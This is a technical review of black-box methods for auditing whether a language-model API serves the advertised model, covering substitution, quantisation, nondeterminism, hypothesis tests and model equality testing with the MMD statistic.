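# Black-box auditing of deployed language models: signals, statistical power and query cost

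## What a black-box audit tests

A black-box audit tries to establish whether an API serves the model the customer is paying for, by sending requests and studying the replies. Companies that run large language models mostly sell access through an API, an interface that takes in text from a customer's program and returns text. The customer chooses a model by name and pays by the amount of text, while the model's billions of numerical weights stay on the provider's machines. Even when the weights are public, customers may still depend on a provider. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that most people who want to use Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, have to go through a third party because of its size.

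An endpoint is one provider's address for one advertised model, and the claimed model is the model the provider advertises there. The auditor always compares the endpoint with a reference, which can be a copy of the claimed model on the auditor's own hardware, the developer's own endpoint, or the same endpoint at an earlier date. There may also be a relay between the customer and the developer, which is a reseller that forwards requests to other companies' endpoints and chooses which one to use.

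### What can change without notice

The crudest change a provider can make is to serve a different model from the one requested. One motive is price. The most expensive of the 16 commercial endpoints in the *KBF* experiments (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) charged 100 times as much per input token as the cheapest. A provider can answer every request with the cheaper model (full substitution) or only a fraction of them (partial substitution), and that fraction is the substitution rate, ε. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also mentions load balancing, where a provider may send overflow requests to a related model when the requested one is busy.

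The right model can also run in a cheaper form. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 8 instead of the 16 the developer released. This saves memory and often time, but slightly changes the model's output. The provider may also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, perhaps to block a new way around its safety rules.

A system prompt, the block of instructions that a provider places ahead of the customer's text, can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Grok, as deployed on X, had three incidents of this kind in 2025; xAI, its developer, attributed two to rogue employees and one to a bad update. Changes to the product around a model can also affect its behaviour. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced several weeks of complaints about the company's programming tool to a lower default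 for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and a new system-prompt line that capped the length of answers and lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. The API was unaffected, so an audit of it would correctly have found nothing wrong.

Some hidden changes apply only to certain requests. In a document published with its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic described measures to limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, such as work on pretraining pipelines or chip design. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage. The model still replied, and the user got no sign of the restriction. Anthropic later apologized in a statement to Fortune (2026) and said it would make the measures visible. It had estimated that they affected roughly 0.03% of traffic,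 so an auditor who sent 1,000 ordinary requests would have triggered the restriction 0.3 times on average.

The best-documented example of a plain fault is also Anthropic's. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), from 5 August 2025 a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could take in a million tokens at once. The error affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration.

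Users had been complaining since early August, but the company opened an investigation only towards the end of the month. It wrote that its own evaluations had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The 16% figure is an average over all traffic, and hardly any customer experienced that rate. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups probably went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one misrouted message. Misrouting of the same model peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A clean result for one endpoint is therefore weak evidence about another that sells the same model, or even about another customer of the same endpoint.

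### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (128,256 of them for Llama 3). A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which the customer can usually set. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. With only three tokens, whose logits are 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the first token rises to 87% and the last falls below 2%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. The logarithm of a token's probability at temperature 1 is its log-probability, or logprob, and some endpoints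 return it for the few most likely tokens. Many providers also drop unlikely tokens before drawing, for instance by keeping only the most likely tokens that together make up 99% of the probability.

At any ordinary temperature, an unchanged model gives different replies to the same prompt. In practice, replies also vary at temperature 0, which should make them identical, because rounding errors vary from one run to the next. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which customers can't control or observe.

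*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines essay by Horace He, measured the effect. Given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, the open model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". A rounding error can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, and the rest of the text can then differ too. With arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, though generation was slower.

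Logprobs vary for the same reasons. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that each token's logprob fluctuated around its own average. One odd reply or logprob is therefore weak evidence, so an auditor has to compare frequencies statistically.

### How a hypothesis test reaches a verdict

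Suppose an auditor runs the claimed model and finds that it answers "No" to a yes-or-no prompt 20% of the time. The auditor then sends the same prompt to the endpoint 20 times and gets 8 noes. An endpoint serving the claimed model should return about 4.

The null hypothesis is that nothing is wrong and the endpoint also says "No" with probability 20%. If so, 8 or more noes in 20 calls would occur by chance in 3.2% of audits. This 3.2% is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis holds. It is not the probability that the provider is honest, which would also depend on how common dishonest providers are.

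A careful auditor fixes the decision rule before making any calls. If the rule is to flag an endpoint when at least 8 of 20 calls return "No", the false-alarm rate, or the share of unchanged endpoints flagged, is 3.2%. Lowering the threshold to 7 would raise that rate to 8.7%, above the customary limit of 5%. Power is the probability that the audit flags an endpoint that has changed, and it depends on the size of the change. If a substitute model answers every request and returns "No" half the time, 20 calls detect it with a probability of 87%. If the provider sends the substitute only a tenth of the requests, the overall rate of "No" answers rises only from 20% to 23%, and power falls to about 7%. Reaching 80% power would then take roughly 1,100 calls.

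The prompt matters as much as the number of calls. Suppose instead that the claimed model never says "No" to some prompt and the substitute says it half the time. A single "No" then reveals the substitution, and 32 calls are enough for 80% power at the same substitution rate of 10%. Real models rarely differ this clearly, but much of the skill in auditing is getting closer to this case by looking for atypical responses, which score beyond a threshold that the reference model rarely crosses. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, show that when a substitute produces enough of these responses, the number of calls needed grows only in rough inverse proportion to the substitution rate, whereas in the 20%-against-50% example, halving the rate would roughly quadruple the number of calls.

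The auditor usually does not know the reference's true frequencies either, and so has to sample both the endpoint and the reference. A permutation test can compare the two samples. The auditor measures the gap between the two sets of replies, then pools them, shuffles the pool into two random groups and measures the gap again, repeating the shuffle many times. If the endpoint and the reference are the same, it makes no difference which one a reply came from, and the real gap should look like the shuffled ones. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the real one.

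The query budget is the number of calls one audit makes to the audited endpoint. It excludes reference samples and the auditor's own computing, either of which may cost more. AUROC is the probability that a test gives a changed endpoint a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers like AUROC because it does not require a cut-off score. However, an auditor needs a cut-off to decide whether to accuse a provider, and a good AUROC alone does not show how often such accusations would be false.

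### Three questions

Most customers want to know whether an endpoint serves the claimed model. Cai and colleagues define an honest endpoint as one whose distribution of replies equals that of the specified model for every prompt in the customer's line of work. To test this, the auditor needs a trusted sample of the claimed model's replies, because any fault in the sample carries over to the verdict. The sample can come from public weights or, for a closed model, from the developer's own endpoint.

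An auditor can test whether an endpoint has changed since last month by comparing its current replies with its earlier ones. This needs no outside reference, which makes the test practical for closed models. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), the null hypothesis is that the model's parameters are equal at the two dates. But an endpoint that served the wrong model from the first day will pass every such test as long as it keeps serving that model.

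To answer "What share of my requests goes elsewhere?", an auditor estimates ε. Zhang and colleagues write the endpoint's output as a mixture, (1 − ε)P + εR, where P is the claimed model, R is the substitute and ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute. In the yes-or-no example, P answers "No" 20% of the time and R does so 50% of the time. If the endpoint answers "No" 35% of the time, the estimate is ε = (35 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 50%. This calculation requires knowing how often the substitute answers "No". An auditor who has no idea what the substitute is can still use the fact that no model answers "No" more than 100% of the time, which gives a lower bound on ε of (35 − 20) / (100 − 20), or about 19%.

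Both numbers are valid only if the provider picks requests to divert at random. Fang and colleagues warn that if routing depends on a request's content, or on whether it looks like an audit, the estimate may not represent the customer's traffic. Sticky routing of the kind Anthropic described would also make both numbers unreliable, because 200 calls in one session might provide little more information than a single call.

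### Sensitive tests and stable fingerprints

Sensitivity matters most when an audit tests whether a model has changed over time. Chauvin and colleagues designed their 2025 logprob test to detect a single step of fine-tuning. They do not try to distinguish a new model from a new graphics chip, because they argue that any systematic difference can break an application or spoil a research result. That approach is reasonable for a developer whose product has just stopped working.

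A test that reacts to differences in chips, default temperatures and system prompts is a poor basis for an accusation of fraud. Two honest companies that run the same weights may differ in all three, and the test will then flag one of them if the auditor uses the other as the reference. Fang and colleagues therefore look for a fingerprint, a pattern of answers that the claimed model repeats under any reasonable set-up and other models do not. They treat the false-alarm rate as the main safety measure because a false accusation can seriously harm an honest provider. Zhang and colleagues also exclude changes of temperature or decoding from the audit's targets, arguing that a provider that bills by the token makes no extra profit from them. That argument only concerns the provider's motive, which may not matter to a customer whose answers got worse.

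*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, accounts for the difference in its null hypothesis, which is that some legitimate configuration of the claimed model could have produced the replies. The auditor has to list these configurations. This composite null protects honest providers but reduces power, because each configuration on the list gives a substitute model another way to pass as the claimed one.

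What belongs on the list is partly a matter of judgement, and researchers have made different choices. Gao and colleagues include 16-bit copies of a model among the distortions their test should detect, though it has trouble detecting them. *API-TAIL* treats endpoints with 16-bit or 8-bit weights, and those that state no precision, as clearly honest, and puts 4-bit endpoints in a separate category. If the provider has advertised a precision, that determines which copies count as the claimed model. If not, the auditor has to decide before the first call whether an 8-bit copy counts, because choosing after seeing the results makes the stated false-alarm rate meaningless.

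## Choosing a method by the signals available

An auditor can rule out most methods before comparing their accuracy, because each one needs something the endpoint returns or the auditor already has. A few test calls and the developer's documentation are usually enough to show which of the eight main methods remain.

### Does the endpoint return log-probabilities?

Only one of the eight methods needs logprobs. Logprob tracking (LT), from a 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues, sends a one-letter prompt and compares each token's average logprob on two dates. To see where LT would work, Chauvin and colleagues tried all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers and 500 models. They got a valid reply from 710, and 164 of those (23%) returned logprobs on request. Azure and Fireworks AI returned logprobs for the 5 most likely tokens, xAI for 8, and the other providers for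 20. Many of the failed calls hit rate limits, especially on free endpoints, so the number of reachable endpoints changes from one attempt to the next.

That figure covers a whole marketplace, including many small open models. Access to logprobs on closed flagship models has since narrowed. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists the logprob access of nine OpenAI and Google models and the Claude family as of September 2026. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro return up to 20 logprobs per token. Google stopped offering them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. GPT-5 returns none, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most 5, and only in some configurations. The list covers models rather than endpoints, so it does not update the 23%, but it does show that LT will often be unavailable for the expensive models that a dishonest reseller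 has most reason to replace.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, the model returns logprobs only when reasoning effort, which controls how much it reasons before it answers, is set to "none". Requests for logprobs fail at any other setting. "None" is the default, so an auditor can run LT on GPT-5.4. But a customer who has reasoning switched on would then be monitoring a configuration they don't use, and could miss a change that affects only the reasoning.

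Documentation can also mislead. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on watermarking, surveys interfaces that document logprobs and lists up to 20 for OpenAI's, four times what Hsiao reports for GPT-5.4. It also lists DeepSeek's, with a warning that some endpoints for reasoning models may restrict the option. One call that requests logprobs will show whether a particular endpoint returns them, but the interface may later change. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 requests that came through OpenRouter, though not from those sent to its own API. An auditor running a one-token test on that route then had to pay for up to 16.

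### Can the auditor run the claimed model?

If the weights are public and the auditor has the hardware to run the model, two more methods become possible. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced the rank-based uniformity test (RUT), which checks where each reply from the API ranks among the local copy's replies to the same prompt. API-TAIL counts the replies that remain atypical of the local copy after an adjustment for temperature.

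Both methods score text by token probabilities, but the endpoint does not need to return logprobs. The auditor runs the returned text through the local copy and reads off the probability that the copy gives to each token.

Logprobs from the endpoint could not replace scoring the reply with a local copy of the claimed model, because they come from whichever model wrote the reply. Suppose a substitute model chooses a word it considers 60% likely, while the claimed model would have given that word 2%. The endpoint would return a logprob of −0.5, which looks normal. The local copy would give −3.9, and the gap between them is evidence of a substitution. The endpoint's list would also be too short for API-TAIL, which uses the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, not just the top 5 or 20.

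Auditors can use public weights only if they can run the model. *API-TAIL* covers models of 27 and 31 billion parameters, for which scoring 200 replies took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip. RUT needs more local computation. In that paper's comparison, each call to the endpoint required 100 replies from the local copy, so a 200-call audit needed 20,000 local replies. Customers who rent Llama 3.1 405B because it is too big for them to run will have the same difficulty auditing it with a local copy.

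### Is there a trusted endpoint to sample?

For a closed model, three methods can use a trusted endpoint, normally the developer's own, as the reference. Model equality testing (MET), from Gao and colleagues, compares the audited endpoint's replies with those of the reference, which can also be a local copy. KBF, from Fang and colleagues, uses questions about obscure numerical facts that the reference answers consistently, whether correctly or not. IRIS, from Zhang and colleagues, requests random numbers or strings and looks for patterns that differ between models.

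IRIS needs the most preparation because the auditor trains a classifier on samples from the reference and every likely substitute. These samples are reusable, whereas KBF needs new questions for each claimed model.

The auditor also has to make sure that the reference calls reach the trusted endpoint. When Fang and colleagues collected reference answers through OpenRouter, they fixed the provider and disabled fallback routing, which could have sent some calls elsewhere. Their fingerprint depends on how the endpoint serves the model as well as on the weights, so if the developer updates the official endpoint, the auditor has to check that the old reference still holds before blaming a reseller for a difference.

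An auditor with no trusted endpoint can still test which known model the replies resemble. *LLMmap* (2024) does this by sending a fixed set of questions and using a trained classifier to match the replies with a model. The reproduction in *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used only eight questions per model and kept the first 650 characters of each reply. LLMmap suits someone who has bought an application and wants to know which model it uses. It is much less suitable for a customer worried that a model has been compressed, because it was designed to give the same result when a model changes slightly. According to Zhu and colleagues, fingerprinting methods fail to detect quantised substitutes.

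### Is there an earlier sample from the same endpoint?

LT and B3IT compare an endpoint's current behavior with its past behavior. B3IT (Chauvin et al., 2026) uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more first tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. Neither method works for a customer who starts collecting data only after the answers get worse.

A baseline is worth collecting on the first day of a contract, even if nothing seems wrong, because it costs very little. In the 2026 study, finding border inputs and sampling each one 50 times cost $0.0045 per endpoint. An auditor who cannot use either method could instead save ordinary replies and later compare them with new ones using MET, which Chauvin and colleagues used as a rival change detector in both studies.

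### Does the endpoint obey the temperature and show its first token?

B3IT runs at the lowest temperature, where a prompt that isn't a border input should always produce the same first token. If the endpoint ignores the temperature setting, many ordinary prompts will produce different first tokens and be mistaken for border inputs, and the test will lose sensitivity.

A gateway can ignore a sampling setting without returning an error. OpenRouter notes that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature or the two settings that exclude unlikely tokens, and that its gateway ignores them, so a request with a temperature of 0 succeeds but the setting has no effect. OpenAI's interface is easier to audit in this respect, because GPT-5.4 returns an error if a request sets the temperature while reasoning is on.

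An auditor can check whether an endpoint applies the temperature setting by sending an open-ended prompt ten times at the lowest temperature and ten times at 1. If the most likely reply has a probability of 50% at temperature 1, an endpoint that ignores the setting has about a 0.1% chance of returning that reply ten times in a row. Using one low temperature throughout an audit is best, because Chauvin and colleagues found that many endpoints seem to behave differently at exactly 0 than the trend just above 0 would suggest.

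MET, RUT and IRIS need the endpoint to use the same decoding settings as the reference, whereas API-TAIL and KBF do not assume that it follows the requested settings. Using provider documentation and a short test of parameters, *API-TAIL* separated 10 of 36 endpoints from the clearly honest ones because they ignored the temperature, added a system prompt or used 4-bit weights. The temperature setting does not affect LT, because logprobs describe the model's probabilities before temperature is applied.

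The first token is harder to get from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before the answer. For each of 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues tried a plain query, then one with reasoning switched off, then a series of small reasoning budgets. If the endpoint returned the reasoning, they read the first word of it. This procedure failed on two endpoints, both serving OpenAI's open gpt-oss models through Amazon, because Amazon's service hid the reasoning. They found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 endpoints.

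That percentage is weak evidence about flagship models, because the researchers excluded any endpoint whose input and output prices averaged more than $0.50 per million tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 averages $24. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, thinking is always enabled on that model and counts towards the output limit. A request with a small limit can therefore end before the model gives any answer. The guide also tells developers to omit the temperature setting.

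### What each method needs

| Method | Log-probabilities from the endpoint | Local weights | Reference samples | Target-specific probe | Temperature control | Audit question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MET | No | Optional | Trusted endpoint or local copy | No | Same setting as the reference | Is this the claimed model? |
| RUT | No (computed locally) | Yes | Local copy, many replies per prompt | No | Same setting as the reference | Is this the claimed model? |
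| API-TAIL | No (computed locally) | Yes | Local copy, to set the threshold | No | No | Is this the claimed model on every request? |
| LT | Yes | No | Same endpoint, earlier | No | No | Has the endpoint changed? |
| B3IT | No | No | Same endpoint, earlier | Yes, for each endpoint | Yes, lowest setting | Has the endpoint changed? |
| KBF | No | No | Official endpoint | Yes | No | Is this the claimed model, and what share goes to a known substitute? |
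| IRIS | No | No | Trusted endpoint and likely substitutes | No | Same setting as the reference | Is this the claimed model, and if not, which model is it and for what share of requests? |
| LLMmap | No | No | Stored fingerprints of known models | No | No | Which known model is this? |

A provider may treat recognisable test prompts differently from ordinary traffic, so some methods use prompts that resemble a customer's own. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and API-TAIL's test set adds code and mathematics in English and Chinese. KBF's short factual questions are also meant to look ordinary, and the auditor can generate a fresh set privately. Ordinary prompts also test the endpoint on the kind of work the customer pays for. LT and B3IT give up that advantage for very cheap queries of about one token.

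Half the methods in the table can't be used on a reseller's Claude Fable 5.2 endpoint. The endpoint provides neither logprobs nor weights, so LT, RUT and API-TAIL are impossible. It also lacks a temperature setting and a dependable first token, so B3IT fails. Anthropic sells access to the model without an approval process, so the auditor can use Anthropic's own endpoint as the reference for KBF, IRIS or MET. LLMmap could help only if its library included the model. Nearly every method is available for an open model such as Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on one graphics chip, so the auditor can choose by accuracy and cost.

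The hardest case is a closed model whose developer is itself under suspicion, because no independent reference exists and the auditor can only compare the endpoint with its own earlier behavior. The two methods designed for this comparison are unavailable for Claude Fable 5.2, so the auditor would have to adapt MET, KBF or IRIS, using saved replies from the same endpoint as the reference.

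## Comparing returned text with reference samples

In model equality testing (MET), the auditor sends each prompt several times to both the endpoint and the reference, then tests whether one model could have written both batches of replies. Gao and colleagues published the method in October 2024, and most later tests build on it or try to outperform it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models from one-token answers, calls MET the "central empirical motivation" for this work because Gao and colleagues found that about a third of the commercial Llama endpoints they tested did not match Meta's weights.

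In the earlier yes-or-no example, the auditor could count how often each answer came back. This doesn't work for longer replies. With Llama 3's vocabulary, the number of possible 50-token replies has more than 250 digits, so two batches from the same model may have no replies in common. MET therefore measures how similar the replies are.

### Measuring the gap between two batches

If both batches come from one model, a reply should resemble those in the other batch as much as those in its own. If they come from different models, replies will usually resemble their own batch more. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) puts a number on this. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed it for comparing samples of any kind, and MET applies it to text:

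MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2 E[k(y, w)]

Here P is the reference and Q is the endpoint. The replies y and y′ are independent draws from P, w and w′ are independent draws from Q, and E is the average over all possible draws. The kernel, k, is a function that scores how similar two texts are. The first two terms measure agreement within each side, and the third measures agreement between the sides. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is 0. (Strictly, this formula gives the square of the distance that Gretton and colleagues define, but the auditing papers call it the MMD.)

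Of the kernels that Gao and colleagues tried, a very simple one worked best. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token:

k(y, w) = Σₜ 1{yₜ = wₜ}, for t = 1, …, L

The term 1{yₜ = wₜ} is 1 if the tokens at position t match and 0 otherwise. L is the maximum reply length, and the test pads shorter replies with a special token. Two replies to different prompts always score 0.

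An auditor has a limited number of replies, N from each side, and estimates the MMD from them:

[Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)] / (N(N − 1)) − 2 Σᵢ,ⱼ k(yᵢ, wⱼ) / N²

The condition i ≠ j excludes comparisons of a reply with itself, which would always give a perfect score. As Gretton and colleagues point out, the estimate can therefore be negative, although the true value can't.

### A worked example

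Suppose the auditor sends the same prompt twice to the reference and twice to the endpoint, and treats each word as a token. The reference returns "the cat sat down" and "the cat sat still". The endpoint returns "the dog sat down" and "a dog ran off". The two reference replies match at three positions, and the two endpoint replies match at one. The four pairs of one reference reply and one endpoint reply match at 3, 0, 2 and 0 positions, an average of 1.25. The statistic is 3 + 1 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5.

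A permutation test checks whether 1.5 is unusually large by regrouping the same four replies. They can be split into two pairs in only three ways.

| Split | Matches within each pair | Average matches across pairs | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the cat sat down", "the cat sat still" / "the dog sat down", "a dog ran off" (the real one) | 3 and 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| "the cat sat down", "the dog sat down" / "the cat sat still", "a dog ran off" | 3 and 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
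| "the cat sat down", "a dog ran off" / "the cat sat still", "the dog sat down" | 0 and 2 | 1.75 | −1.5 |

The real split gives the largest statistic, which is the strongest evidence four replies can provide. But if the endpoint serves the reference model, each of the three splits is equally likely to be the real one, so the p-value is 1/3. There are 10 splits with three replies per side and 35 with four, so an auditor using a single prompt needs at least four replies per side to get a p-value below 5%, and the real split must still give the largest statistic of all 35.

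Larger batches have too many splits to list, so the software tests a random sample of them. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the safe formula as (b + 1) / (m + 1), where m is the number of shuffles and b is the number that produce a statistic at least as large as the real split's. The added 1 counts the real split, which is also one of the possible splits. The algorithm in the MET paper uses b/m, which can be 0.

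The difference hardly matters for a single audit, but it matters for a survey of many endpoints. With 100 shuffles, the number in the usage example for Gao and colleagues' Python package, an honest endpoint has a 1 in 101 chance of a p-value of 0. An auditor who checks 30 honest endpoints has a 26% chance of at least one such result. No correction for the number of tests will remove it, because 0 is below any threshold.

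Simulation is the other way to get a p-value. The auditor repeatedly draws two batches of replies from the reference and counts how often they differ by at least as much as the endpoint's batch differs from the reference's. This takes far more reference replies than permutation. Gao and colleagues generated 15,000 per prompt from each full-precision model. They warned that permutation might have less power, but found similar power when they repeated some experiments with it on Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, using only 20 simulated audits per setting. An auditor who pays for each reference reply will almost certainly want permutation.

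### Why exact matches fail on long replies

A more obvious kernel would score 1 when two replies are identical and 0 otherwise. In theory it is the better choice, because its MMD is 0 only if the two models give every reply with the same probability, so with enough samples it will detect any difference.

Long replies almost never repeat. If two replies that have matched so far have an 80% chance of matching at the next token, they will be identical for 50 tokens about once in 70,000 pairs. An audit with 25 prompts and 10 replies per prompt on each side has only 4,750 pairs of replies to the same prompt. In most such audits no two replies are identical, so every score is 0 and the statistic is 0 for every shuffle, no matter how different the models are.

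In experiments with Wikipedia prompts, the exact-match kernel detected 4-bit and 8-bit copies of Llama-3 8B in only about 5% of audits, while the Hamming kernel detected the 4-bit copy in 93% and the 8-bit copy in 79%. Exact matching did better on programming tasks, where it detected the 4-bit copy in 77% of audits, probably because programs leave less room for variation. A kernel based on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, detected the 4-bit copy in only 15% of audits on Wikipedia prompts.

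The Hamming kernel works better because it counts matches at individual positions, even when two replies aren't identical. But the resulting MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the reference answers "black cat" half the time and "white dog" the other half, while the endpoint answers "black dog" and "white cat" equally often. They never give the same answer, but each word appears equally often at each position in both sets of answers, so the MMD is 0. Such an exact match in word frequencies is unlikely in practice when the answers differ this much, but some changes to a model may affect which words occur together more than how often each word occurs.

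### Results on 2024 models

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues compared 32-bit copies of five open models with copies they had altered. They either quantised the model to 16, 8 or 4 bits or added a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text later. The 25 prompts each asked the model to continue a 100-character snippet of Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian. For each comparison, they drew 250 replies from each copy, an average of 10 per prompt, at temperature 1 and with a limit of 50 tokens. They allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%, estimated power from 100 simulated audits, and repeated the experiment with ten different sets of prompts.

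The Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%. This median covers quantised and watermarked copies only, and it hides large differences between models, as the fuller results for eight models show (in percent, without the 16-bit copies):

| Claimed model | Watermark | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | Unaltered copy (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100 | 93 | 79 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62 | 100 | 8 | 5 |
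| Llama-3 70B | 97 | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 89 | 30 | 4 |
| OLMo 7B | 47 | 99 | 36 | 6 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 75 | 63 | 24 | 6 |

The test always detected 8-bit copies of the two 70B models, but it flagged an 8-bit copy of Gemma-2 9B no more often than the unaltered model. Passing the test is therefore strong evidence against 8-bit weights for some models and no evidence for others. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the results vary too much to predict the test's power for a 2026 model. If the claimed model's weights are public, the auditor can make an 8-bit copy and measure the test's power against it before calling the endpoint.

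The test was weak at detecting 16-bit copies, and its power rose only slowly as samples grew from 250 to 2,500 replies per side. Other tests in the same experiment eventually reached full power, so the difference is detectable, but the Hamming kernel is poor at detecting it. When Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints, they counted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as honest, so they didn't need to tell the two apart.

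The choice of prompts also affects the test's power. The test detected the 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B in 11% of audits with only English prompts and in 100% with only French or Spanish prompts. A customer who works in English could use French prompts to find out whether the weights are compressed, but a positive result would be weak evidence that the English answers had got worse. Adding more prompts, with 10 replies to each, also raised power.

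The test also detected fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 extra examples of either the Wikipedia task or programming. After one pass through the data, 42 training steps at a low learning rate, power was already above 50% in both cases. The programming result is more surprising because the audit prompts had nothing to do with code. It suggests that fine-tuning a model for one purpose will usually change its answers on other tasks.

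For full substitution, they tested replacements from a pool of 13 models, including five from OpenAI. The test caught swaps between families in 100% of audits. Swaps within the Llama family were harder to detect. The paper's main text gives two examples with Llama-3.1 8B as the claimed model, where power was 75% when Llama-3.1 70B replaced it and 76% when Llama-3 8B did. Neither swap would save a provider much money. In the full results, power within the family ranges from 53% to 100%. The lowest figure is for a customer who pays for Llama-3.1 70B and gets Llama-3.1 8B, the swap a dishonest provider has most reason to make. Size differences help detection less than one might expect, because models from one family write more alike than models of similar size from different families.

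In each of these experiments, the altered or substitute model wrote all of the endpoint's replies. Partial substitution is much harder to detect with MMD. If a provider diverts a fraction ε of requests, each token's frequency moves only a fraction ε of the way towards the substitute's. The MMD adds up the squares of these shifts, so it is ε² times its value under full substitution, or one hundredth at a substitution rate of 10%. The number of replies needed therefore grows as fast as in the earlier yes-or-no example.

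### From simulation to a real endpoint

The figures above for altered copies come from comparing tokens, but most endpoints return plain text. Comparing the text character by character reduces power, which for Llama-3 8B fell from 93% to 38% against the 4-bit copy and from 79% to 30% against the 8-bit copy. The lower figures better reflect what a customer can expect from 250 calls. With 50 replies per prompt instead of 10, power against the same two copies rose to 100% and 96%. That takes 1,250 calls, which Gao and colleagues put at less than $5 per audit at 2024 prices. If the claimed model's tokenizer is public, the auditor can also convert the returned text back into tokens, which should recover some of the lost power.

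Small differences in formatting can cause false alarms because the Hamming kernel compares fixed positions. Zhu and colleagues ran the character version on Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral 7B, which left out the space at the start of each reply. This shifted every later character by one position, and the test flagged the endpoint in 100% of trials. After they restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. An auditor should remove leading and trailing spaces from both batches before comparing them.

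The reference must also receive exactly the same input as the endpoint. Software wraps a customer's message in a template before the model reads it, and the default template for Llama 3.1 adds the current date. Gao and colleagues compared the input token count reported by each API with the count for their own version of the prompt. They concluded that providers were not using the dated template, and switched their reference to the older Llama 3 template. This check needs no extra queries on any endpoint that reports token usage.

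When the reference samples came from a model at temperature 1 and the samples compared with them came from the same model at 0.5 or 1.5, the test flagged the difference in 97% to 100% of audits.

### Why each prompt needs several replies

MET doesn't work with only one reply per prompt and side, because it measures how much replies from the same side agree with each other. Sending each prompt once would let the same budget cover more of the customer's work, but it leaves no same-side pairs to compare, so the first two terms of the formula are 0 and only the negative term remains. When the replies are shuffled, a prompt's two replies either stay on opposite sides, which leaves their contribution unchanged, or end up on the same side, where any match between them raises the statistic. Every shuffle therefore gives a value at least as large as the real one, and the p-value is always 1, even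 if the endpoint is serving a completely different model.

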